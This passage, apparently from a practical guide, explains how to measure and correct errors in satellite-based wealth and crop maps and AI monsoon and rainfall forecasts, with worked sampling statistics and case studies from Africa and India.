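A slope of 1 would mean the predictions spread out as much as the true values. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) reports the slope for about 69,000 survey clusters, each a village or urban neighbourhood, in 30 African countries. The models predicted the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts assets such as a television, a car or a flush toilet. R² was about 0.75 and the average slope was 0.79, close to what the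 formula predicts.

If the average score is 32, a village with a true score of 12 gets a prediction of about 32 − 0.79 × 20 = 16, and a village with a true score of 72 gets about 64. If the poverty line is 20, a village with a true score of 17 gets a prediction just above the line on average.

Yield maps shrink the differences between fields more because their R² is lower. The best random-split score in Adjei's study of African maize was 0.30. With a slope of 0.30, a field that yields one tonne per hectare less than average would appear on the map as 0.3 tonnes below average. An agronomist looking for failing fields would see a nearly uniform map.

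Stretching the predictions until the slope is 1 gives a fairer picture of the gap between rich and poor districts but makes the map less accurate for a single village. The researchers also trained models with a penalty for errors in the richest or poorest fifth of places. These models had a slope of 0.99, but their R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70.

Researchers can also estimate the slope on labelled data and correct it without retraining the model. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud found that such corrections work well, but they split their data at random, so the test villages came from the same countries as the training villages. In a new country, the general level of the predictions can be wrong too. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, found that their model still ranked places well in countries left out of training,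 with a squared correlation above 0.65, but that its absolute level was off, an error that only local data can reveal.

### What the errors do to aid targeting

Governments have used satellite wealth maps to direct social assistance in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023), Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock simulated such programmes in ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and India. In each country they trained a model on 75% of the regions and used it to pick the poorest 20% of the remaining regions. The model picked between 54% and 71% of the regions that ranked in the poorest 20% in survey data.

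Programmes restricted to rural areas did worse in some countries, finding as few as 38% of the poorest regions. Much of a wealth map's accuracy comes from distinguishing cities from countryside, which helps little when every candidate is a village.

Uniform shrinkage lowers the estimates for richer urban areas and raises them for poorer rural ones. This alone would not change which places rank as poorest, but it can change the order when combined with other errors. In eight of the ten countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than survey data would have given them. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth follows urbanisation less closely, they received 2 to 3 points more. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the models there associate cities with wealth and miss the urban poor.

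Adjusting the predictions separately for urban and rural areas often brought the allocation closer to the correct one. This required knowing which regions were actually urban, since guessing from satellite data did not help in most countries. The adjustment also made the allocation worse where the main error was missing the urban poor.

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, show how uncertain even a good wealth map is for a single place. Their model has an R² of 0.75 across 38 African countries. They measured its uncertainty with conformal prediction, which checks the model's intervals on labelled places kept out of training and widens them until they contain the true value as often as intended. The median 90% interval was 28.7 points wide. An interval that wide, centred on the average score, runs from 18 to 47, or from households with few durable assets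 to households with a television and a refrigerator.

With a poverty line at 20, the model's single best estimates misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13% of those above it. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues then allowed the method to label neighbourhoods "indeterminate". By calibrating it separately on places above and below the line, they held both error rates to 5% while classifying 69% of neighbourhoods. The remaining 31% would need a survey.

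An aid programme built on this idea gives aid without a survey where the model confidently predicts wealth below the line, withholds it where the model confidently predicts wealth above the line, and surveys the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, it delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everywhere or giving to everyone. Part of the advantage comes from the assumed budget, which equals the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would leave nothing to hand out. With a larger budget, surveying everywhere would look better.

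The error limits hold only if the calibration sites resemble the places where the programme operates. They also hold only on average, so one district can have far more errors than another. The researchers therefore recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

For a map with classes, such as cropland and other land, the check can follow these steps.

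1. Define the class, the area and the year. Definitions differ between maps. The WorldCover map counts only annual crops, while the GFSAD map also includes fallow fields and plantations such as coffee. Without a written definition, a labeller may count a coffee farm as a map error when the two merely use different definitions.

2. Look at the map beside high-resolution images to see what kinds of mistake to expect. In one area of southern Togo, *Cropland Mapping using Geospatial Embeddings* (2025) found that the GLAD map labelled built-up land as crops, while a map made from AlphaEarth embeddings labelled some shrubs and trees as crops.

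3. Divide the area by map class and calculate each class's share of the land. These parts are called strata. Then let a computer draw random points within each stratum.

4. Label every point without looking at the map, by visiting it or by examining images from the whole growing season. Have a second person label the points independently.

5. Weight the results by the share of land in each stratum. The next part of this section shows how.

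Stratifying by map class ensures that a rare class gets enough points. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), a study of a map in the United States, instead drew 385 points at random from the whole area, because strata based on the existing US crop map would have tied the sample to the map being tested. As a result, only about 15% of the points, or roughly 58, were in the cultivated class.

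Stratifying by a map does not bias the estimate as long as the weights are correct, because every location still has a known chance of selection. The sample is less efficient for judging other maps, though, because their classes fall in different places. A ministry with one candidate map should stratify by that map, while one comparing several can draw a simple random sample or, as Hao and colleagues did, use strata based on where two maps disagree.

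The test points must also stay out of training. Kerner and colleagues published their points and asked researchers to use them only for a final check. The evaluation in *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) uses 400 of them to train a classifier and 2,156 to test it. That split is sound for comparing embeddings, but any later check of the resulting map must leave out the 400 training points.

### Estimating area and accuracy

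In an invented example, a map shows cropland on 40% of a district. Surveyors check 100 random points in each class:

| Map class | Share of land | Points checked | Really cropland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 40% | 100 | 70 |
| Other land | 60% | 100 | 15 |

The estimated cropland area adds the real cropland in both classes:

cropland = 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.28 + 0.09 = 37% of the district

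The map is right about 70% of its cropland and 85% of its other land, so its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 79%. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, comes from each class's share of land, the share p of its points that are cropland, and its number of points n:

standard error² = sum over classes of [share² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)]

The variance of the estimated cropland share is 0.4² × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 99 for mapped cropland plus 0.6² × 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 99 for other land, or about 0.0008. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 5.6 points, so the true cropland share probably lies between 31% and 43%. The map's overall accuracy has the same standard error.

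The mapped figure of 40% is within that range, but the map is wrong on 21% of the land. It incorrectly shows cropland on 12% of the district and misses cropland on another 9%. These errors mostly cancel in the total, so the map could be used to estimate the district's total cropland but would be a poor guide to individual fields.

Skipping the weights gives wrong answers. Of the 200 points, 85 are cropland, which would put cropland at 42.5% of the area instead of 37%. Recall would come out as 70 ÷ 85, or 82%, instead of the weighted 0.28 ÷ 0.37, or 76%.

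The difference between unweighted and weighted accuracy grows when the class is rare. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) used equal numbers of points in mapped tree crops and other land, and reports a precision of 82% and a recall of 95%. In the countries with enough data, the map shows 7.87 million hectares of tree crops, but the weighted estimate is 9.91 million, with a margin of 2.08 million. If 82% of the mapped area is correct, the map correctly identifies about 6.5 million hectares, or about two-thirds of the estimated area. The 95% recall is therefore probably unweighted.

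Cropland that the map misses also widens the margin of error. Suppose a map shows cropland on 2% of a dry country, and one of 100 points checked outside that cropland turns out to be a field. That point adds about 1 percentage point to the estimated cropland area, half as much as all the mapped cropland. A planner can reduce this problem by making a separate stratum of land where the map is likely to miss fields, such as the land around mapped cropland, and checking more points there.

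### How many points, and how far apart

For a simple random sample, surveyors can work out the number of points before they start:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 385 sample points if the expected accuracy is 50%, the most demanding case, and 246 if it is 80%. *Is sub-metre resolution necessary for cocoa mapping?* (2026) describes a check in Côte d'Ivoire that stopped adding sample points once the margin for every map fell to 5 percentage points. It took between 222 and 382 sample points in each of nine types of landscape, 2,990 in all. A separate accuracy figure for each district requires a full sample in each one.

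Visiting scattered random points is expensive, so surveyors often label several points per village. Points in one village tend to be alike, which makes each extra point less informative. For m points per village, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation between points in the same village

The table applies this to the invented district, assuming a correlation of 0.3. In the clustered designs, surveyors check only one map class in each village.

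| Design | Points in total | 95% margin for cropland area |
|---|---|---|
| 25 scattered points per class | 50 | ±11.3 |
| 50 scattered points per class | 100 | ±7.9 |
| 100 scattered points per class | 200 | ±5.6 |
| 400 scattered points per class | 800 | ±2.8 |
| 20 villages per class, 5 points each | 200 | ±8.2 |
| 10 villages per class, 10 points each | 200 | ±10.7 |
| 10 villages per class, 50 points each | 1,000 | ±9.8 |

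Halving the margin of error takes four times as many scattered points. In the clustered designs, visiting more villages helps far more than labelling more points in each. With 10 villages per class, going from 200 sample points to 1,000 lowers the margin by less than 1 percentage point. An analyst who treated those 1,000 points as independent would report a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the real one.

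### Combining a few labels with many predictions

The map can also make a small sample more informative. Prediction-powered inference starts from the average prediction over the whole region and corrects it by the average error at the labelled points:

estimate = average prediction everywhere − average of (prediction − label) at the labelled points

Suppose a wealth map gives an average score of 30 for a region's 5,000 villages. Surveyors visit 50 villages chosen at random and find that the map's scores are 6 points too high on average, so they lower the regional estimate to 24. If true wealth has a standard deviation of 16 points across villages, the 50 surveys alone would give a standard error of 16 ÷ √50, or 2.3 points. If the map's errors have a standard deviation of only 8 points, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 8 ÷ √50, or 1.1 points. Without the map, surveyors would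 need to visit about 200 villages to get the same standard error.

The correction removes the map's average error in the region, whether that error comes from shrinkage or from predictions that are too high or too low overall. It does not show which villages are poor. In an example in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the method needed 21 labelled parcels to show that the Amazon had lost forest, compared with 35 for labels alone. Uncorrected satellite predictions gave a narrow interval that missed the true share of forest lost.

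A bad map can make the corrected estimate noisier than one based on the labels alone. Analysts can prevent this by multiplying every prediction in the formula by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the predictions are biased, and that a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as one based on the labels alone.

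In the cropland example, suppose surveyors had drawn 200 points at random from the whole district, with 80 in mapped cropland and 120 elsewhere. The standard error would be 3.4 points with the labels alone, 3.2 with the uncorrected weight of 1 on the map, and 2.8 with the best weight, 0.55. The best weight is the difference between the shares of real cropland in the two map classes (70% − 15%), and its standard error is the same as the stratified sample's. If both classes had the same share of real cropland, the map would contain no information, so the best weight would be zero and the estimate would depend only on the labels.

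With the best weight, the share of labels saved roughly equals the squared correlation between predictions and truth in the target region. This share is 31% for the cropland map and 75% for the invented wealth map. Because the savings depend on accuracy in the target region, a map's global score may overstate the savings there.

*Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) points out that survey statisticians have combined a complete but imperfect record with a small sample since at least the 1970s. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) extends the idea from averages to the relationship between two mapped quantities, since estimates from the map alone can be wrong. The simple formulas assume that labels are sampled independently at random, so clustered visits widen the margin of error here too.

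Correcting a map with very few labels can add more error through noise than it removes in bias. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud compared estimates of how World Bank and Chinese aid projects affected village wealth. With fresh labels for 10% of the villages, correcting the map with prediction-powered inference gave an average error of 0.73 index points, compared with 0.69 for the uncorrected map. With more labels, prediction-powered inference became the most accurate method they tried.

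### What can go wrong with the labels

These margins cover only chance differences in which points were sampled. They don't include errors in how surveyors reached or labelled the points, and a larger sample would not reduce those errors.

If surveyors label only what they can see from a road, they measure the map's accuracy only on roadside land. Suppose a map is 90% accurate on the fifth of a district near roads and 70% accurate elsewhere. Its true accuracy is 74%, but a roadside sample will give about 90%, however many points it contains. A computer should pick random points across the whole district before the survey starts, and labellers can use images for any points that nobody can reach.

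Dropping difficult points has a similar effect. In the cocoa study, labellers replaced points they could not interpret, for example because of cloud. Kerner and colleagues discarded points on which their labellers disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably also removes places that are hard to map, so the maps' scores may be somewhat too high. A report should state how many points were dropped and how the result changes if the map was wrong at all of them.

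Position errors matter most on small plots. A square half-hectare plot is about 71 metres across, so a surveyor who records a position from a path 50 metres away may label the neighbour's field. Recording the position from the middle of the plot avoids this, and tracing the plot's boundary is better. A 2025 quality framework described by FAO covers the precision of coordinates and whether satellites can observe the crop. It also uses satellite greenness records to find fields that don't match others labelled as the same crop.

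Some surveys deliberately shift the coordinates they publish. The Demographic and Health Surveys move urban clusters by up to 2 kilometres and rural ones by up to 5, so a rural village could be anywhere in a circle of 79 square kilometres around its published position. These data can test a map of average wealth over a wide area but not a map of single fields.

Labellers' mistakes, like a classifier's, can greatly inflate the estimated area of a rare crop. Many people can recognise a ploughed field in an image, but telling sorghum from maize usually takes a visit. If sorghum grows in 5% of fields, and labellers mislabel one in ten sorghum fields and one in ten of the others, they will label 14% of fields as sorghum. An agronomist can visit a random subset of the points to measure the error rate, which the analyst can then use to correct the estimate.

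Checking a map against an old survey counts any real change since the survey as map error. Researchers are increasingly tempted to use old surveys now that the Demographic and Health Surveys and other programmes have lost funding. Zheng and colleagues found that an earlier census predicted village wealth about a decade later with an R² of 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. In Mozambique, using the new national average for every village would have been more accurate than using the old figures.

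Where nobody can collect new labels, *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) suggests publishing a second map. It would show where someone has verified the stated uncertainty against local data, where the only evidence is a test on a held-out region, and where nobody has checked it.

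## Adapting a model to a new region, or deciding not to use it

When a local sample shows that a model works poorly in its target region, the user can adapt the model or use something else. The table lists the options roughly in order of cost.

| Option | What it requires | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Match the inputs | A local crop calendar and a check of units and dates | Input shift caused by the wrong season or different processing |
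| Recalibrate | Crop statistics or past local measurements | Frequency shift, and forecasts that are too high, too low or too confident |
| Use simpler features | Retraining on the source data | Dependence on details that exist only in the source region |
| Add local labels to the source data | Field visits | Part of a relation shift |
| Train only on local labels | The same field visits | Relation shift |
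| Fall back on climatology, a national average or an existing map | Almost nothing | No errors in the model, but it sets the score to beat |

Falling back comes last only because people usually consider it last. It is available from the start, so any other option is worth using only if it does better.

### Matching the inputs and recalibrating

A local crop calendar prevents wrong-season failures like the one the Prithvi crop model had in Illinois. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (Tong and Wang, 2025) shifted the image dates by six months for Southern Hemisphere countries, so that each model received images from the local summer.

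The researchers also altered the training data at random, moving the growing season earlier or later, stretching or shortening it, and making fields slightly brighter or darker. A model trained on many possible calendars should depend less on the calendar of its source region. These changes raised the accuracy of a model trained in France and tested in the United States from 73% to 80%, without any US labels. Models trained in the United States gained less than 2 percentage points, probably because US fields already cover many climates and planting dates.

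Recalibration can correct a frequency shift if the user knows how common each crop is in both regions:

corrected weight of a crop = model's probability × (share in target region ÷ share in source region)

Suppose a classifier was trained in a region with 60% maize and 40% wheat, and it gives a pixel in the target region a 70% chance of maize. According to official statistics, the target region has 10% maize and 90% wheat. Multiplying each crop's probability by its share in the target region and dividing by its share in the training region gives 0.7 × 10 ÷ 60 = 0.117 for maize and 0.3 × 90 ÷ 40 = 0.675 for wheat. Dividing each by their sum gives 15% for maize and 85% for wheat. The calculation assumes that each crop looks the same in both regions, so it cannot correct for a relation shift.

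### AlphaEarth in US counties and Indian fields

Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, tried most of these options in a study from October 2026. They compared AlphaEarth's 64-number embeddings with three small sets of hand-made features:

- spectral: a field's typical brightness in six Sentinel-2 bands during the growing season
- NDVI: the highest and lowest values of a greenness index, the difference between them, and the date of the peak
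- harmonic: the height and timing of a smooth yearly curve fitted to the observations

The researchers first trained models to identify alfalfa, maize, soybeans and winter wheat in four US counties, then tested them on a fifth. Averaged over four algorithms, the embeddings had a macro-F1 of 0.82, while the hand-made features scored 0.37 to 0.45. The length of the embeddings does not explain this lead, because a random forest still scored 0.85 after the researchers compressed the 64 numbers into six, compared with 0.49 for all 15 hand-made features. The variety of the training data mattered more, as the embeddings scored only 0.49 with one training county instead of four.

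The researchers then tested how well models transferred between the United States and India, where surveyors had recorded the winter crops of 3,890 small fields, nearly all in Uttar Pradesh. This test covered only maize, rice and wheat. No model was trained on labels from the country where it was tested.

| Features | Trained and tested in US | US model in India | Share kept | Trained and tested in India | Indian model in US | Share kept |
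|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.98 | 0.16 | 16% | 0.83 | 0.22 | 28% |
| NDVI | 0.72 | 0.47 | 68% | 0.70 | 0.57 | 82% |
| Harmonic | 0.82 | 0.48 | 60% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 93% |
| Spectral | 0.85 | 0.04 | 5% | 0.87 | 0.02 | 2% |

The shares are relative to a slightly stricter test within each country, which kept test fields in separate 10-kilometre blocks. Because the seasonal features started from lower scores, the shares make them look better than they are. The absolute scores of 0.47 to 0.61 are too low for most uses.

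The embeddings did worse than labelling every Indian field wheat, which needs no satellite data. That guess gives a macro-F1 of about 0.30, because wheat makes up about 83% of the Indian fields with these three crops. In the run that the researchers examined in detail, the US model labelled 96% of the Indian fields maize, and the Indian model labelled every US field wheat. Anyone with district crop statistics would notice such a map at once. The errors would be harder to catch if a model got the crop shares about right but put crops in the wrong fields.

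Recalibration did not help here. Without crop statistics, software can estimate each crop's share from the model's own predictions and then apply the correction above. But the US model labelled almost everything maize with high confidence, so the software estimated that Uttar Pradesh grew only maize. The macro-F1 stayed at 0.07 to 0.10.

The spectral features failed because the Indian and US tables stored brightness in different units, with a typical blue-band value of 40.5 in one and 0.064 in the other. When the researchers rescaled each region by its own average and spread, the US model's score in India rose from 0.03 to 0.20. The same rescaling lowered the harmonic features' scores from 0.49 to 0.35 for the US model in India, and from 0.62 to 0.20 for the Indian model in the US. The harmonic features' 60 to 93% therefore depends on whether the data are rescaled this way. NDVI kept most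 of its score after rescaling, but lost nearly half of it when the researchers also removed the date of peak greenness.

### Why the Indian embeddings were at a disadvantage

Two choices in the study make AlphaEarth look worse in India than it might be. The study averaged the embeddings over a 160 by 160 metre square (2.56 hectares) around a point in each field, but the median Indian field covers 0.147 hectares, about 6% of that square. The hand-made features used only pixels inside the field.

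The embedding's dates also did not match the growing season. Each AlphaEarth embedding summarises a calendar year, and the researchers used the one for 2021. Indian farmers had sown these crops in late 2020 and harvested them by April 2021, so the embedding missed the first half of the season and included eight months after it. The hand-made features covered November to April.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that field size, dates, window size and other factors all changed together between the two countries. Their result shows how the embeddings perform when used this way, but not how well AlphaEarth can transfer. The embeddings scored 0.83 within India, so they contained enough information to tell the crops apart. Averaging only the pixels inside each field (about 15 for the median field) and combining the 2020 and 2021 embeddings would test the explanation.

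### How many local labels a model needs

Goyal and colleagues also labelled 5, 20 or 50 fields per crop in the target country. They either added these to the source data or trained a new model on them alone. The table shows the macro-F1 in India.

| Training data | Spectral | NDVI | Harmonic | Embeddings | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fields only | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
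| US fields and 5 Indian fields per crop | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 5 Indian fields per crop | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| US fields and 50 Indian fields per crop | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 50 Indian fields per crop | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Training on local fields alone did at least as well as training on local and source fields together in 27 of 30 comparisons, which covered transfer in both directions between the United States and India. With 50 local fields per crop, embeddings scored 0.64 in India when trained on local fields alone and 0.50 when US fields were added. In the United States, they scored 0.97 with local fields alone and 0.92 with Indian fields added. The source fields probably hurt because they outnumbered the local ones, so the model mostly fitted the source country. Giving the local fields more weight might help, but the researchers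 did not test this.

The choice of features mattered as much as the number of labels. In India, spectral features with 5 labelled fields per crop did better than embeddings with 50. The spectral features hardly improved with more labels, while the score for the full set of features rose from 0.63 to 0.83. A team that can visit only a few fields should start with simple features measured inside the field boundary, and try richer inputs as it collects more labels.

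The US figure of 0.97 is a poor guide to performance in other regions. About 98% of the US rice fields are in one county and 96% of the wheat fields are in another, so a model that recognises the county can usually infer the crop. A model given only the county's name scored 0.71.

The Indian scores are probably somewhat too high as well, because the researchers drew the labelled fields at random from the whole dataset, and random splits inflate a model's scores.

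Finding fifty fields of each crop can also take many more than fifty visits. Only 3.3% of the surveyed Indian fields grew rice, so a team visiting fields at random would need about 1,500 visits to find 50 rice fields, and about 150 to find five. An extension officer who knows where farmers grow rice can shorten the search for training data, but the fields for the final accuracy check should still come from a random sample.

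### Where other crop studies disagree

Tong and Wang got a different ranking. They collected about 300,000 samples of six crops from eight countries, trained models in one country and tested them in another. Each column of the table shows the average result for three pairs of countries. CropNet is their own small neural network, which uses ten satellite bands at five-day intervals through the season.

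| Accuracy without local labels | Neighbouring countries | Different continents | Different hemispheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth embeddings | 94% | 60% | 35% |
| Harmonic features | 74% | 60% | 55% |
| CropNet with altered training data | 97% | 84% | 80% |

AlphaEarth transferred very well from France to Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Its results across continents ranged from 40% between France and China to 80% between France and the United States. It did worst across hemispheres, where the calendar-year embedding again splits the growing season. Farmers in Argentina and Australia grow summer crops from about November to May, so the 2023 embedding combines the end of one season with the start of the next.

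In both studies, AlphaEarth did badly when its calendar year did not match the local season. Their results differ for simple harmonic features, which transferred about as well as anything in Goyal and colleagues' test but were far behind between neighbouring countries in Tong and Wang's. The studies used different versions of these features, with five numbers per field in one and 35 in the other, and covered different countries and crops.

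Tong and Wang conclude that the full seasonal record transfers better than either summary. Their test favours large fields, though. None of its eight countries is in Africa or South Asia, and they removed a 30-metre strip inside the edges of the mapped crops to avoid mislabelled pixels. That would leave only an 11-metre square in the middle of a square half-hectare plot. They also discarded samples with too many cloudy gaps, which are common in the rain-fed tropics.

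A study in Senegal tested small fields directly. Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal*, trained models on one year's crops and tested them on another year in the same area, where most fields are smaller than two hectares. The share of correct labels was:

| Inputs | Trained and tested in 2018 | 2018 model in 2019 | 2019 model in 2018 |
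|---|---|---|---|
| TESSERA embeddings | 85% | 63% | 56% |
| AlphaEarth embeddings | 78% | 36% | 45% |
| Hand-built seasonal metrics | 76% | 17% | 19% |

The hand-built metrics did worse than random guessing among the five crop classes, which would be right 20% of the time. Goyal and colleagues found the opposite pattern, although they used different features and tested a change of country, not of year. The researchers who tested the change of year suggest that AlphaEarth blurs the crop's seasonal signal and the edges of fields because it combines many data sources with information from the surrounding landscape. TESSERA uses only time series from two satellite missions.

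Even TESSERA's result is modest. Millet grew in 53% of the labelled fields in 2019, so labelling every field millet would have been right about half the time. The low scores may also reflect crop rotation. Farmers there usually alternate groundnut and millet, so a model that partly recognises the place would predict last year's crop, which is usually wrong. Lisaius and colleagues did not test this.

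The paper attributes part of the decline to the labels. Surveyors recorded 78% of groundnut fields as mixed with another crop in 2018 and none in 2019, which suggests that they changed their method. Adding local labels helps only if surveyors record them consistently.

The three studies do not support a general rule that either embeddings or simple features transfer better. The easiest reliable way to choose is to label a few dozen local fields, try several feature sets on them, and test the best one on a separate random sample.

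### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million Indian farmers

Weather models need adapting too, and India's monsoon forecasts show one way to do it. Farmers who sow after the first rains can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so they need to know when continuous rain will start locally. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physical model predict that date.

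They defined the onset as the start of the first five-day wet spell of the usual size for the place after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala, at India's southern tip. Ignoring earlier rain removed about 74% of false starts. They ran each model twice a week from early May, as a forecaster would, and compared the forecasts with rain gauge data. The baseline was the average onset date since 1901.

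Most models predicted onset better than the average date did up to 15 days ahead, with errors about two days smaller in central India. At longer lead times, most were only about as good as the average date, although some ensembles had skill up to about 20 days ahead. All the ensembles were overconfident. Because most AI models had trained on data from 1979 onwards, the researchers also tested them on 1965 to 1978, using gauge records that few other tropical countries have.

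They chose AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, for practical reasons as well as accuracy. They excluded GraphCast because its forecasts lacked skill several weeks ahead, and GenCast because it took too much computing to test on many past years. FuXi, another AI model, missed the onset completely in some years.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, then set a harder baseline. A fixed average date ignores something every farmer knows, which is whether the rains have already come. Their "evolving-expectations" baseline updates the historical odds each week:

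chance of onset next week = share of past years with onset in that week ÷ share of past years with onset still to come

In one region, the rains started in the week after 26 June in 9% of past years. They had already started by 26 June in about 79% of past years, so if they have not, the chance that they start in the following week rises to 42%. The researchers concluded that nobody should send farmers a forecast that cannot beat this baseline. The AI models on their own did not beat it for forecasts more than one week ahead.

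So the researchers blended the two models with the baseline. They used past years to fit a regression that weights the historical odds for each of the next four weeks, along with the wettest five-day period and driest ten-day period in each model's forecast. A forecast wet spell gets more weight on dates when a lasting onset is likely, and less when a dry spell usually follows. The regression also corrects the models' overconfidence.

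The Brier score averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the onset came that week and 0 if it did not. In tests on years from 2000 to 2024 that were left out of the fitting, the blend's Brier score for the first week was about 15% better than the evolving baseline's and 25% better than the fixed climatology's. The blend still had a smaller advantage four weeks ahead.

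In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted the blended forecasts each week to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The monsoon reached the mainland eight days early that year, then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend predicted the dry period and beat both baselines. Its Brier score was about 20% better than fixed climatology's, but mostly because climatology did badly in the unusual season. The blend was about as accurate as in a normal year.

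The 2025 forecasts covered one season and 28 grid cells, each about 220 kilometres wide. Neighbouring cells share much of their weather, so the season provides few independent tests. The researchers left seven cells out of the score because the rains there had started before the first message went out. Farmers in those cells got no useful warning, however accurate the model was. The researchers had also excluded areas where dry spells often follow the first rains and where onset dates vary widely within a cell. The results don't apply to those areas, which may need forecasts most.

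There is less evidence about what farmers did. In a phone survey after a 2024 pilot with different forecasts, 90% of farmers found the information useful for planting, according to *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* by PxD, the non-profit that sent the messages. The survey asked for opinions, so it cannot show whether anyone planted at a better time. Aitken and colleagues argue that the best test is whether farmers change their decisions, since yields in a single season depend on too much else. That test works only if farmers understand the forecast and its probabilities are right.

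In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI forecasts of monsoon onset, which cover 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). The 2025 scores were for far larger cells, so they are not evidence of accuracy at block scale. The 2026 season would be a hard test, because the monsoon ran late after the department, in a separate forecast, had predicted an early arrival in Kerala (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*).

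Other countries may soon use similar methods. NeuralGCM is due to reach 30 countries within two years, according to the news report *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*. Few of them have 124 years of rain gauge records like India's. Aitken and colleagues found that the blend lost little skill when they fitted the historical odds to fewer years, but those years still came from India's gauge network. A country without such a network would also struggle to score the forecasts.

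### Corrected rainfall forecasts in East Africa

The weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia use a forecast that corrects ECMWF's physical model instead of replacing it. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (Cooper, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that turns ECMWF's 50-member ensemble into 1,000 detailed rainfall maps. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes maps while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The real maps come from the satellite product IMERG and cover 2018 to 2021.

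The forecast had to beat a strong form of climatology. For each forecast date, this baseline used the IMERG values from every day within 15 days of that date in each year from 2001 to 2021, or 31 × 21 = 651 possible outcomes. The researchers scored forecasts from June 2023 to June 2024 with the CRPS.

Averaged over the region, ECMWF's uncorrected forecasts of daily rain were worse than climatology after two to three days, while those corrected by the neural network stayed better for all seven days tested. Isotonic recalibration improved the ECMWF forecasts about as much and brought GraphCast and FuXi to a similar level. GraphCast had the best regional average because it did well in the Congo Basin and Sudan, but the neural network was better in the densely populated parts of Kenya, Ethiopia and Uganda.

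Even after correction, the forecasts were not reliably better than climatology over the Congo rainforest, and the correction helped little or not at all in northern Somalia, southern Sudan and the deserts. Cooper and colleagues also scored forecasts for a second year, from September 2024, and warn that the gain in western Ethiopia is not robust. The network underestimated the chance of rain above about 80 mm a day even more than ECMWF's model did. A further correction fixed this but made the average score worse, so a flood forecaster and a farmer might want different versions.

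The main weakness is that the researchers used IMERG satellite data both to train the network and to score it. They suspect that IMERG has errors over swamps in South Sudan and Tanzania, which the network partly learned to reproduce. They also did not compare the network's forecasts with those the two weather services already make with their own local models, although the services' forecasters have to choose between them.

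The system produces a week of forecasts in under 30 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. It has been in routine use for about three years, so local forecasters have had time to find its faults.

### Deploying an imperfect model when the alternative is nothing

The argument for deploying a model is that some people now get no usable forecast or map. Farmers must choose a sowing date whether or not they have a forecast. Masiwal and colleagues argue that open AI models let poorer countries make their own ensembles and test them against their own records. In East Africa, the corrected forecasts of daily rainfall were useful at least seven days ahead, up from two or three. Waiting for a model as accurate as Europe's would have delayed that gain for years.

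An argument against using a model in a new region is that people there usually have other information. Farmers know when the rains usually start and whether they have started, and ministries have old statistics. Aitken and colleagues show that a forecast can harm people who take it at face value if it is worse than what they already knew.

Suppose a farmer who sows early gains $30 if the rains last, and loses $70 if a dry spell kills the seedlings. Sowing early pays only if the chance of lasting rain is above:

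loss ÷ (loss + gain) = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

If the true chance is 60% but an overconfident forecast gives 80%, the farmer sows and loses an average of 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30 = $10. With no forecast, the farmer would have waited and lost nothing. A neighbour with drought-tolerant seed, who would lose only $20, gains $10 on average from sowing on the same date. Given a calibrated forecast of 60%, the farmer would wait and the neighbour would sow, whereas advising everyone to sow would leave the farmer worse off on average.

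Scale adds to the risk because a wrong message to millions could lead whole districts to replant at once, whereas neighbours can share seed with a single farmer who misjudges the rains. A free map may also make it harder to justify paying for the survey that would reveal its errors. Both risks are inferences, not findings from these programmes.

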